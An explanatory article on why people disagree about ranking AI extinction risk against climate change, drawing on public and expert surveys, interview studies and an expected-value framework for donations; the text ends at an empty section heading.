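# Why People Disagree About Whether AI Risk or Climate Change Should Come First

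## What are people comparing when they rank AI risk against climate change?

Climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each do harm worldwide, and people who worry about humanity's future disagree over which should come first. Some rank the danger from AI far above climate change, others rank it far below, and a few doubt that it belongs in the ranking at all. These rankings influence where people donate and which careers they choose.

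Two loose groups do most of the arguing, and many people belong to both. One is concerned with existential risk, roughly the risk that humanity dies out or never recovers from a catastrophe. It includes philosophers, AI researchers, some donors, and the staff of a few small institutes, mostly in Britain and the United States. The other group is concerned with climate change and is much larger, including scientists, campaigners, officials and ordinary voters. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, searched a catalogue of academic work for documents on global catastrophic risks and found that AI is the largest topic, with climate change a close second. When the US Congress ordered an assessment of the gravest global risks in 2022, its list of six included both AI and sudden, severe changes to the climate, according to *Global Existential Risks*, from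 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research institute RAND, then assessed them side by side.

In this dispute, "AI risk" means the risk that advanced AI causes an existential or global catastrophe. It excludes other harms from AI, such as lost jobs, biased software and propaganda, so a person can worry a great deal about those and still think AI risk is negligible.

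### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." The statement does not mention climate change. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does not explain why, though it mentions climate scientists among the signatories. Commenters on a forum post about the release, *Statement on AI Extinction*, speculated about the omission. One was surprised by it, because climate change seemed to be the one major risk that the world was handling well. Others thought it shrewd, because a comparison with climate change might anger both American parties, and many people might refuse to treat the two risks as equally serious.

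Bill McKibben, a veteran climate campaigner, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023), a journalist at *Fortune*, asked McKibben why he had signed, given the danger of drawing attention away from the climate. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that "we might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion". Meyer was sceptical about the risk of extinction and much more worried that AI would fray society as social media has.

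### Extinction, catastrophe and the long term

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. Usage varies, and American law restricts existential risk to extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

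Writers on climate often use "existential" in another sense. Of the climate papers that Jehn and colleagues reviewed, only two explored what an existential risk from climate change would be. Under the first definition, a threat to the survival and basic needs of a single community or nation is enough. The second is based on temperature and labels warming above 5°C "beyond catastrophic". So a campaigner who calls climate change existential for a low-lying island state and a philosopher who denies that it is an existential risk may agree on the facts.

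People may also be counting different routes to disaster. A danger poses a direct risk if it could cause extinction by itself, and an indirect risk if it could make other dangers, such as war or famine, more likely or worse. In its profile *Climate change*, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, tries to estimate both. It concludes that climate change almost certainly won't cause extinction directly, and that its worst potential consequences come through other dangers, such as conflict between great powers. Someone who counts only the direct risk will therefore give climate change a lower figure than someone who also counts the indirect risk.

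Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it has supported much work on AI risk. Its members typically look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction to the movement, gives the example of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values. It compares the few thousand researchers who work on alignment with the hundreds of thousands or more who make AI more powerful.

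Many in the movement are drawn to longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are a key moral priority, or the most important one. In *'Longtermism'* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the second version "strong longtermism". Climate campaigners also talk about future generations, but Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) note in *Essays on Longtermism* that the familiar calls for long-term thinking about climate change cover decades or perhaps a century, whereas longtermists take seriously the effects of present actions thousands or even millions of years from now.

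### Four meanings of "priority"

Pollsters and researchers use the word "priority", or words close to it, for at least four things.

Over half of young people across the world worry that climate change has doomed humanity, according to 80,000 Hours. This shows that many are afraid, but not how likely they think that outcome is.

How likely people think a risk is depends heavily on which event they have in mind. A person can be sure that climate change will do serious damage this century and almost as sure that it won't cause extinction. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people attending a Harvard talk on the dangers of superhuman AI separately about likelihood and priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement calling AI risk a global priority, yet 43% put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 40%. At least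 a third of the respondents therefore considered AI risk a global priority while thinking the catastrophe less likely than not.

Importance to society means how big a problem is and how much total attention it deserves. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) cites a 2022 poll of 21,000 people in 22 countries, in which 36% placed climate change and environmental protection among the world's top three problems. The 2023 statement also concerns importance to society. It lists AI alongside other risks without ranking it above any of them, so someone who ranks climate change first can sign it without contradiction.

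The fourth meaning concerns where the next unit of money or work should go, given what everyone else is already doing. This depends partly on neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem already receives, which is used as a sign of how much extra resources would achieve. People are assumed to take the best opportunities first, so the hundredth person to work on a problem will usually achieve more than the hundred-thousandth. In 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its category of most pressing problems, largely for this reason. Annual climate finance had nearly doubled, from about $640 billion in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion. The new ranking was not a verdict on the importance of climate change, and 80,000 Hours wrote in the same announcement that society should spend more on the problem than it does.

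The same person can rank AI risk and climate change differently depending on the question, so a survey could place that person in either camp. A woman whose town floods every other winter, for example, might worry most about climate change but think AI is more likely to wipe out humanity. She might want the government to treat climate change as the bigger problem because it is already hurting people, yet give $100 of her own to an AI safety group because so few others do.

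### The value of extra effort

The fourth meaning is the one that lends itself to arithmetic:

> value of extra effort = probability of the catastrophe × loss if it happens × share of the risk removed by that effort

In an invented example, Anna has $10 million to donate. She thinks AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity, which would be a loss of 100 units of whatever she values, and that her donation would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. She gives a climate catastrophe a 10% chance and a loss of 50 units, but so much money already goes to the climate that her donation would remove only one millionth of that risk. Multiplying chance by loss gives 5 units for climate change and 2 for AI, so she considers climate change the bigger problem. By her estimates, her donation would still do forty times as much good if it went to AI.

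Tom agrees with Anna about everything except the probability of an AI catastrophe, which he puts at 1 in 5,000, so he gives to the climate. Ruth accepts Tom's probabilities and his view of what money can do, but she is a longtermist. She multiplies the loss if AI ended humanity by a thousand to count the generations who would never live, while she expects humanity to recover from the climate catastrophe, so she puts AI first, as Anna does. Karim shares Anna's probabilities and losses but gives to the climate because he thinks that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe and that $10 million would remove perhaps a ten-millionth of the risk. A pollster who asked these four only for their rankings would find two on each side but wouldn't learn why they disagree.

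80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* divides the same quantity differently, into scale × solvability × neglectedness. Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved, solvability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase from one extra person or dollar. When the three are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar. Scale includes both probability and loss, and the other two factors together give the share of the risk removed. Neglectedness can dominate the result. For example, $10 million is a 10% increase for a field that has $100 million, but an increase of less than 0.001% for climate finance.

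Neither version is neutral in practice. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, and that narrowly defined problems tend to rank above broad ones, as malaria ranks above global health. The second caveat applies here because "AI risk" covers only the catastrophic end of what AI might do, while "climate change" usually covers everything from heatwaves to collapse. A neglected area of climate policy might rank much higher than climate change as a whole. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight.

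The harm from climate change also depends on how much warming occurs, so it is hard to treat as a single catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. In one projection cited by 80,000 Hours, warming of 2.4°C causes 9 million extra deaths by 2100, and warming of 4.1°C causes 83 million. To account for this range, one can multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. This sum is the expected value, and Anna's 5 units were a crude example.

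### Five explanations

Anna and her friends differ by construction. Why real people differ is an empirical question, and the usual answers fall under five headings.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Different probabilities | People who put AI first give AI catastrophe much higher odds, and people who give the same odds rank the two dangers alike | People with the same odds still rank them differently, or the gap in odds is too small to change the order |
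| Ways of judging evidence | Estimates stay apart after both sides study the same material, and the gap follows how far people trust theoretical argument over track record | Estimates converge once people share what they know |
| Values | The ranking follows the weight people give to distant generations or to present suffering, even among people who give the same odds | Both sides weigh these things alike |
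| Community and employer | People's rankings shift towards those around them after they join a group or take a job | People held the same view before they joined, and membership leaves it unchanged |
| Political and social identity | The ranking follows party or camp, and people judge a warning by who gives it | Party and camp make little difference, and worry about one danger goes with worry about the other |

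The headings can overlap. A new job might change a person's estimate of the odds, which might then change their ranking. In that case, the first and fourth rows both apply.

A correlation seldom shows why people rank the two risks as they do. Surveys of effective altruists suggest that they rank AI higher than the general public does. They might give higher odds of an AI catastrophe, trust abstract arguments more, care more about the far future, or simply have picked up their friends' opinions. Any of these would produce the same correlation. A person's ranking can also influence the odds they give. Someone who long ago decided that climate change comes first may give an AI catastrophe low odds because low odds fit that decision.

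When a group shares a view, it can also be hard to tell whether people joined because they already held it (selection) or came to hold it after joining (influence). In *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA*, a member of the movement describes moving from climate change to animal welfare and then to existential risk over about eighteen months of involvement. That looks like influence, although people who are ready to change their minds about causes may be more likely to join in the first place.

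The Harvard audience shows both effects. Its members arrived with a median estimate of about 50% for an AI catastrophe, against 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute much of that gap to who chose to come, though their question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. After the talk the median was about 70%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. A poll taken only after the talk would have found the 70% but not how much of it predated the talk. Even the two polls together can't establish how much of the rise the talk's content caused, because there was no comparison group that skipped it. Some of the rise may have come from social pressure in the room, which Kestin and Soares say anonymous polling could reduce but not remove.

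## How do the public and climate scientists rank the two dangers?

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on superhuman AI, so it doesn't represent the public. In 2026 surveys of the general public, two fears about AI ranked above climate change in an American survey, but climate change ranked first and AI second in a survey across 19 countries. Climate scientists' ranking is harder to determine because the best-known surveys of them asked how much warming they expect and did not ask about AI.

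### American fears

Chapman University has surveyed Americans about their fears nearly every year since 2014. It asks a national sample about dozens of fears and ranks them by the share of people who are "afraid or very afraid" (Chapman University, *What are Americans really afraid of?*, 2025).

The 2026 survey questioned more than 1,200 people in the spring, and AI entered the top ten for the first time. Fear of AI "harming the political process" came third, with 51.9%, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh, with 49.7%. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do almost every year. Americans are now more afraid of AI than of climate change, according to Marketplace's radio report on the results, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Lower on the list, however, climate change ranked just above fears that AI will replace people at work and harm personal relationships,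 so which danger ranks higher depends on which fear about AI is compared.

The order of the top ten is also uncertain. Popular Science pointed out that the margin of error, 3.79 percentage points either way, is too large to rank places three to ten reliably. The magazine also reported that Chapman had never asked about AI before, which is wrong. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) found that 46.8% feared AI replacing people in the workforce, while 38.4% feared "climate change impacting where I live". In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), the figures were 49.2% and 41.5%. So at least one fear about AI outranked at least one fear about climate change two years before the headlines. The new questions were about AI's effects on politics and the economy.

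Fear of AI may hardly have changed. In 2025, 49.2% feared AI replacing workers, which missed the top ten. In 2026, 49.7% feared AI hurting the economy, which ranked seventh. A half-point difference can't explain that jump in rank, so the percentage needed to reach the top ten must have fallen. Fear of corrupt officials, which ranked first in both years, fell from 69.1% to 61.1%.

Fear of climate change may have gained ground on fear of AI's effect on jobs, the only AI fear that appears in all three years. It was about eight points behind in 2024 and 2025, and slightly ahead in 2026. This comparison works only if Chapman asked the same climate question each year, since climate change in general probably frightens more people than climate change where they live.

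Chapman also found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. David Brancaccio, who presented the results for Marketplace, said he couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity with AI leads people to trust it or whether technical people are optimists to begin with. The same difficulty in separating influence from selection arises when people join a group.

### Both dangers on one list

Chapman's list splits AI into several fears, so it is hard to compare AI directly with climate change. The French insurer AXA treats each danger as a single item in its *Future Risks Report* (2026). For the report, the pollster Ipsos questioned 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries and 4,345 "experts" in 62 countries and regions between 14 May and 24 June. Each person picked five risks from a list of twenty and ranked them by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years.

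The public ranked climate change first and "artificial intelligence and big data" second, while the experts ranked them in the reverse order. In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), both groups had ranked climate change first, as they had every year since 2018 except 2020, when the pandemic displaced it.

These experts are a poor substitute for climate scientists or AI researchers. According to the French magazine L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026), 89% of them, nearly 3,900 people, come from the insurance company AXA, and the rest come from its professional networks. They may well be good judges of risk, but an insurer's worries about AI are likely to feature lawsuits and hackers. Guillaume Borie, an AXA executive, said three subjects keep coming up among large companies: preparing their staff, working out who is liable when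 an algorithm causes damage, and cyberattacks.

The reasons people gave for choosing AI are similarly practical. According to *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, 34% of both experts and the public pointed to human rights, bias and the misuse of data. Jobs came next, with 28% of experts and 30% of the public, though people under 35 put jobs first. The difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions came third. None of these is an existential or global catastrophe. The horizon of five to ten years also makes the survey less likely to capture concern about a more distant catastrophe, whether from AI or climate change.

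An issue can rank first in this survey without most people choosing it. Only 18% of people aged 65 and over and 13% of those under 45 made climate change their top choice. The age difference is surprising because many young people fear that climate change has doomed humanity, but they may have several other fears as well.

Rankings also don't show how people feel about the items they didn't put first. Brice Teinturier of Ipsos stressed that climate change can slip to second without people worrying about it any less, because a ranking forces them to choose. Among members of the public who picked climate change, 76% said they felt vulnerable to it in daily life, and 67% of those who picked AI said they felt vulnerable to AI. Only 13% of experts thought the authorities were well prepared for climate change, and 9% thought they were well prepared for AI.

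Rankings also vary by region. In Europe, AXA's experts ranked geopolitical instability first, climate change second and AI third. The news may also have affected the results. AXA cautioned that the survey took place amid tension in the Middle East, fears about Ebola and hantavirus, and heatwaves in western Europe, but before the fires and droughts of July and August.

A second international survey is less useful for comparing the two dangers. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* for GZERO Media. That put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Zhang and Johnson list climate change, inflation and war among the world's other big worries, but they do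 not place AI above climate change.

In the Public First survey, losing control of advanced AI was among the most common concerns, along with lost jobs and misuse by bad actors, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Opinion varied widely between countries. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, and Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. A sample from rich countries alone would therefore make the world seem more pessimistic about AI than it is.

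### Extinction and the wording of questions

Far more people say they worry about AI threatening human survival than say AI is likely to end humanity. Three polls show how much the answers depend on the question.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,202 American adults taken between 24 and 27 September 2026, soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers technology in general. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters by the magazine *The Argument*, taken between 29 May and 3 June.

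| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | Concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 14% very concerned, 26% somewhat concerned (41% together, after rounding) |
| Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it is likely |
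| Jain | The voter's two top issues | 6% included AI |

Taken literally, the first two rows are inconsistent. AI is a technology, so anyone who worries that AI will end the human race should also worry that a technology will. Yet Quinnipiac's 73% is 32 points higher than YouGov's figure. The polls differ in timing and sample, but the verbs probably explain much of the gap. A system "could potentially threaten" survival if it poses any risk, and a person who puts that risk at 1% can honestly say she is somewhat concerned. With "will cause the end," she would be saying she worries that it will actually happen.

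People who have ever worked in the technology industry seem to answer much as the general public does. In the YouGov survey, 43% of them were concerned, close to the national figure. They were slightly more likely than the general public to be unconcerned, and less likely to have no opinion.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so by themselves. In response, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Some of that 52% may still have been thinking of a global catastrophe, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a pandemic virus. But fewer people chose the scenario that many AI safety researchers worry about most, in which AI systems act against everyone's wishes.

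The last two rows of the table cover the same voters. Of the whole sample, 25% thought AI extinction likely but did not list AI as a top issue. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought it likely. In the Harvard audience, by contrast, more people called AI risk a priority than expected a catastrophe.

Someone who says AI is likely to wipe out humanity may still care more about two other issues. They may think extinction is centuries away, or that no politician can do anything about it. They may also have answered an unfamiliar question quickly, without meaning much by "likely". And because the list has only two places, a voter who names immediate concerns such as the cost of living and healthcare cannot also name AI.

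Support for regulation is much easier to get. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. They could say yes without giving up any of their other concerns. A politician who saw only the 86% would reach the opposite conclusion about whether to campaign on AI from one who saw only the 6%.

### Changes since 2023

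In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about likely causes of human extinction, including both climate change and AI. More than twice as many named climate change (38%) as AI (17%), while 55% named nuclear war.

That 17%, Jain's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% come from three different questions, so they are weak evidence that fear of extinction from AI has quadrupled. Polls on stopping AI are also weak evidence that the public has calmed down. In 2023, AXA found that 70% of the public wanted a halt to AI research, according to L'ADN. In September 2026, only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, but Quinnipiac offered four options, and another 47% chose to slow down.

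Surveys that repeat the same question are a better guide, but there are few of them. In AXA's surveys, AI rose from seventh to second among the public between 2025 and 2026, and from fourth to first among the experts. Among the experts, it had already risen from fourteenth to fourth in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and then stayed there for three years. L'ADN warns against reading too much into the latest jump, because AXA changed both its expert panel and its list of risks in 2026. Adding or removing a risk can shift the ranks of the others even if nobody changes their mind. Still, a rise of five places among 24,000 people seems too large to be explained by the new list alone, so the public probably does rank AI higher than it did a year earlier.

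Answers to Chapman's repeated questions changed less. Between 2024 and 2025, fear of AI replacing workers rose by 2.4 percentage points and fear of local climate change by 3.1. Each survey had 1,000 to 1,200 respondents, which gives a year-to-year change a margin of error of around five points, so either rise could be due to sampling error.

AI's place among the public's worries seems to have changed. The evidence that climate change has lost its place is much weaker, since the public in AXA's survey still ranked it first in every age group. It is unknown whether Americans now think AI is more likely than climate change to cause human extinction. Quinnipiac's question about human survival covered only AI, so there is no climate figure to compare with its 73%.

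The public doesn't fully agree with either camp in this dispute. Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which puts them closer to AI safety researchers than to people who call that threat science fiction. But hardly any of them treat AI as a top political issue, and the harms they mention first are often ones that the existential risk community sets aside. Polls of the general public can't fully explain why some people campaign to put AI far above climate change or far below it.

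### What climate scientists expect

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its authors are the closest thing to an official group of climate experts, and several surveys have asked them about the future.

The journal *Nature* contacted the 233 living scientists who wrote the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science, and 92 replied (Tollefson, 2021, *Top climate scientists are sceptical that nations will rein in global warming*). Six in ten respondents expected the world to warm by at least 3°C by the end of the century, and 82% expected to see catastrophic impacts of climate change in their own lifetimes.

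Three years later, the *Guardian* newspaper surveyed a larger group. It contacted 843 lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports published since 2018, and 380 answered. Carrington (2024) reported in *World's top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target* that almost 80% expected at least 2.5°C of warming and almost half expected at least 3°C. Only 6% thought governments would keep to the 1.5°C limit. Many of the scientists described a future of famine, conflict and mass migration.

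In both surveys, fewer than half of the authors replied, and a scientist in despair may be more willing to fill in a journalist's questionnaire than one who is fairly calm. The forecasts also depend on politics as much as on physics. Climate scientists are experts on how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but emissions in 2060 will depend on elections, prices and inventions, and a specialist in clouds or ice sheets may know no more about those than any other well-read person.

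An academic survey gave similar results. For *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) questioned 211 IPCC authors. Of these, 86% expected warming to exceed 2°C, and the median estimate was 2.7°C. Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and those who expected more warming tended to think their colleagues did too. They may have absorbed their colleagues' views or assumed that other people think as they do. Either way, scientists' impressions of what their field believes partly reflect their own opinions, and there is no obvious reason why AI researchers would be different.

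These expectations are grim, but they fall short of extinction. "Catastrophic impacts" could mean a heatwave that kills tens of thousands of people or a drought that ruins a country's harvests, and scientists could expect to see several of those in a lifetime without thinking that humanity might die out. Warming of 3°C is well below the 5°C that one classification calls "beyond catastrophic". The projection of 83 million extra deaths by 2100 assumed 4.1°C, more than most of these scientists expect. That toll would be comparable to the Second World War's, though spread over decades, and equal to about 1% of the people now alive. Even if the projection is ten times too low, most of humanity would survive.

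A climate scientist can therefore expect 3°C of warming and spend her career trying to prevent it, but still think the direct risk of extinction is near zero. Her answers about temperature don't show what she thinks of the indirect risk or of AI.

### A survey of both professions

To learn how the two professions differ, a pollster would have to ask climate scientists and AI safety researchers identically worded questions about both dangers. The pollster might ask each person for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the probability that climate change will, directly or by making other dangers worse. The pollster might then repeat both questions for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and ask which problem should get the next $100 million.

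AXA's survey listed both dangers together, but it did not sample the relevant specialists and included no question about extinction. The surveys of IPCC authors reached some of those specialists but covered only climate change. As a result, the two professions' answers can't be compared directly. AI researchers in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% for an AI catastrophe, while the IPCC authors gave a median estimate of 2.7°C for warming.

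This leaves out evidence needed to assess the five explanations. Without climate scientists' estimates of the odds of extinction from AI, we can't tell whether those who rank AI lower do so because they think it less likely or for some other reason. Some might decline to give a number, arguing that no record of past events supports one. Alan Robock's signature on the 2023 statement shows that at least one prominent climate scientist takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, but we don't know how many of his colleagues would have signed it.

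## What reasons do people give in their own words?

Polls show how people rank the two dangers but seldom why. The closest study to this dispute that asked people for their reasons is Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released the statement in 2023.

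### Americans who rejected the 2023 statement

In 2023 Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults online, showed them the statement and asked them to explain briefly why they agreed or disagreed. Of these, 342 disagreed, and two researchers sorted their comments into themes.

| Theme | Share of objectors | What a typical comment argued |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | War, pandemics or climate change matter more |
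| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI won't wipe out humanity, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is too primitive to be a threat now |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI and can switch it off |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good |
| Not capable | 5.0% | A machine has no feelings, so it has no reason to attack |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |

Climate change came up particularly often among the other priorities, although Rethink Priorities gives no separate figure for it. One person wrote that environmental change would make us extinct long before AI could begin to try. Younger objectors cited other priorities more often (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%). "Older" means above the median age of 30, so this mostly compares people in their twenties with everyone else. Rethink Priorities found the age difference while exploring the data and wants a larger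 study to confirm it.

Some people objected to the statement's wording. Many objectors took "alongside" to mean that AI is as serious as nuclear war and pandemics. Someone can reject that comparison and still want governments to act on AI. Many comments mentioned nuclear war and pandemics, which the statement names. It doesn't name climate change, so the people who mentioned it thought of it themselves. Their comments are better evidence of what they care about than the comments on nuclear war.

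The researchers could put one comment under several themes, but they counted only what it explicitly said. If someone wrote only that AI was nothing to worry about, the researchers did not count that as denying that AI could cause extinction. The 23.4% is therefore a minimum, and the other three-quarters do not necessarily think AI could cause extinction.

"Other priorities" and "not yet" appeared together in 7.9% of comments, more than any other pair, but both themes are so common that about 7.8% of comments would contain both even if the themes were unrelated. Rethink Priorities treats the two as linked, and some people did connect them, writing that climate change was closer and powerful AI a long way off. The real link may be stronger than the count suggests, because brief comments leave little room for a second reason.

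These objectors are also not the same group as people who rank climate change first. The analysis left out anyone who agreed with the statement but still considered climate change the bigger problem. The 36% amounts to about 11% of everyone who took the survey.

### The one thing that most worries AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey by University College London. The survey team emailed nearly 100,000 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4% gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%) were all more common answers.

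O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. It shows that most AI researchers aren't thinking of extinction when someone asks about their worries, but not how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and considers a flood of false news all but certain can sincerely name false news. So the 3.4% doesn't contradict the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues dislike that survey because it treated researchers as forecasters and, in their view, hid how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Their own question avoids this problem, but its answers can't be used to estimate the odds of extinction.

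The 3% figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. They used 51 categories and counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. One respondent in the "safety" category warned that human-level AI was approaching and we weren't ready. Together with existential risk, these four categories come to at most 12%, though some of those answers surely concerned something milder. Karanam, the main coder, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". She still thinks such fears are a small part of the picture, and even 12% would support that view.

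The question was only about AI, so the answers don't rank AI against climate change either. Still, 1.3% of respondents named environmental harm from AI, and 1.4% named its use of energy and other resources. One respondent feared that AI's carbon footprint could worsen global warming "to the point society fails". This answer counts under "environment", although it expresses a fear of global catastrophe. Almost no respondents working in companies mentioned the environment (0%, compared with 2% in universities and research organisations).

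About half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% vs. 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% vs. 10%). Researchers who expect very capable AI are therefore more likely to worry about catastrophe, but that expectation is far from enough to produce the worry.

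Members of the public who already worry about AI don't mention extinction much either. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 57% of Americans rate AI's risks to society as high. When asked for their main reason, 27% of this group mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections, 18% misinformation and 17% doubts about control. Those who doubted control may not all share the fears of AI safety researchers. One man among them worried that society would be too slow to regulate. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Americans who considered AI unsafe mostly mentioned inaccuracy, malicious use and weak regulation.

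### Four recurring reasons

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, which a survey's text box doesn't allow. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes Vael Gates's interviews in early 2022 with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), Trötzmüller interviewed 22 effective altruists who doubted that AI could cause extinction or thought the movement overrated the problem. He recruited only sceptics and didn't count how often each argument came up.

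The research group AI Impacts has interviewed people on both sides. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) describes conversations with five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety. Everyone interviewed for *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* was already working to reduce the risk, and AI Impacts warned that these interviewees had an incentive to see the evidence as stronger than it is.

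People often give four reasons for doubting the danger from AI or thinking it can wait: AI is too far off, it hasn't done that kind of harm, the story of how it would is implausible, or people will stay in control. These reasons are easy to confuse, but different evidence would count against each.

Reasons about immediacy concern how soon advanced AI will arrive. Of the 73 researchers who told Gates that it would arrive eventually, 32% expected it within 50 years and 40% in 50 to 200 years, with some giving more than one answer. Past failures also made people doubt that it was near. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees, a translator, had heard for decades that machines were about to take over the job and was still correcting their mistakes. One of the American objectors remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity.

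Some people judge a risk by the harm it has already caused. One of Trötzmüller's sceptics pointed out that there was no evidence of AI killing large numbers of people. Another would believe that a rogue AI was as dangerous as the world's nuclear weapons only after seeing one destroy a city. Climate change does well by this standard because floods and heatwaves already kill people, although nobody has observed it causing anything close to extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what public figures say about AI risk, traces one of their disputes partly to whether arguments for existential risk can be tested at all, so the two sides could still disagree about the danger even if they agreed on everything that has happened so far.

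Some people doubt that an AI catastrophe could happen at all. In Gates's interviews, 22% said that humanity would never build advanced AI, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Trötzmüller's sceptics said that statistical learning lacked some unknown ingredient of intelligence, that computers would run short of power, or that a machine without a body couldn't do much to the physical world. Some granted that a superintelligent AI might exist but thought the world was too chaotic for intelligence alone to control.

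Many of the American objectors made a simple argument that humans would control AI: a computer does what people program it to do and has an off switch. The researchers who told Gates they weren't worried tended to make a more careful one, that engineers would test systems before releasing them or solve the problem in the ordinary course of development. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, held in 2019, Shah, an AI safety researcher, guessed that there was roughly a 90% chance that AI wouldn't cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from longtermists. That was optimistic for an AI safety researcher, but it leaves about a 10% chance of extinction, more risk than most people would accept from a bridge.

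Few of these people compared AI with climate change specifically. Eleven of Gates's 97 interviewees volunteered that advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. One of Trötzmüller's sceptics did compare the two, saying that atmospheric science explains in detail how people can affect the climate, whereas the case for AI safety seemed to consist of analogies.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in May 2023 that he didn't want to devalue climate change but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (Fortune, 2023). Part of his reason, given in the same interview, was that it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change (Insurance Journal, 2023). The lack of a clear remedy made AI more worrying to him, whereas the sceptic wanted to see a clear mechanism before spending money on AI safety.

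### "Not yet" since 2023

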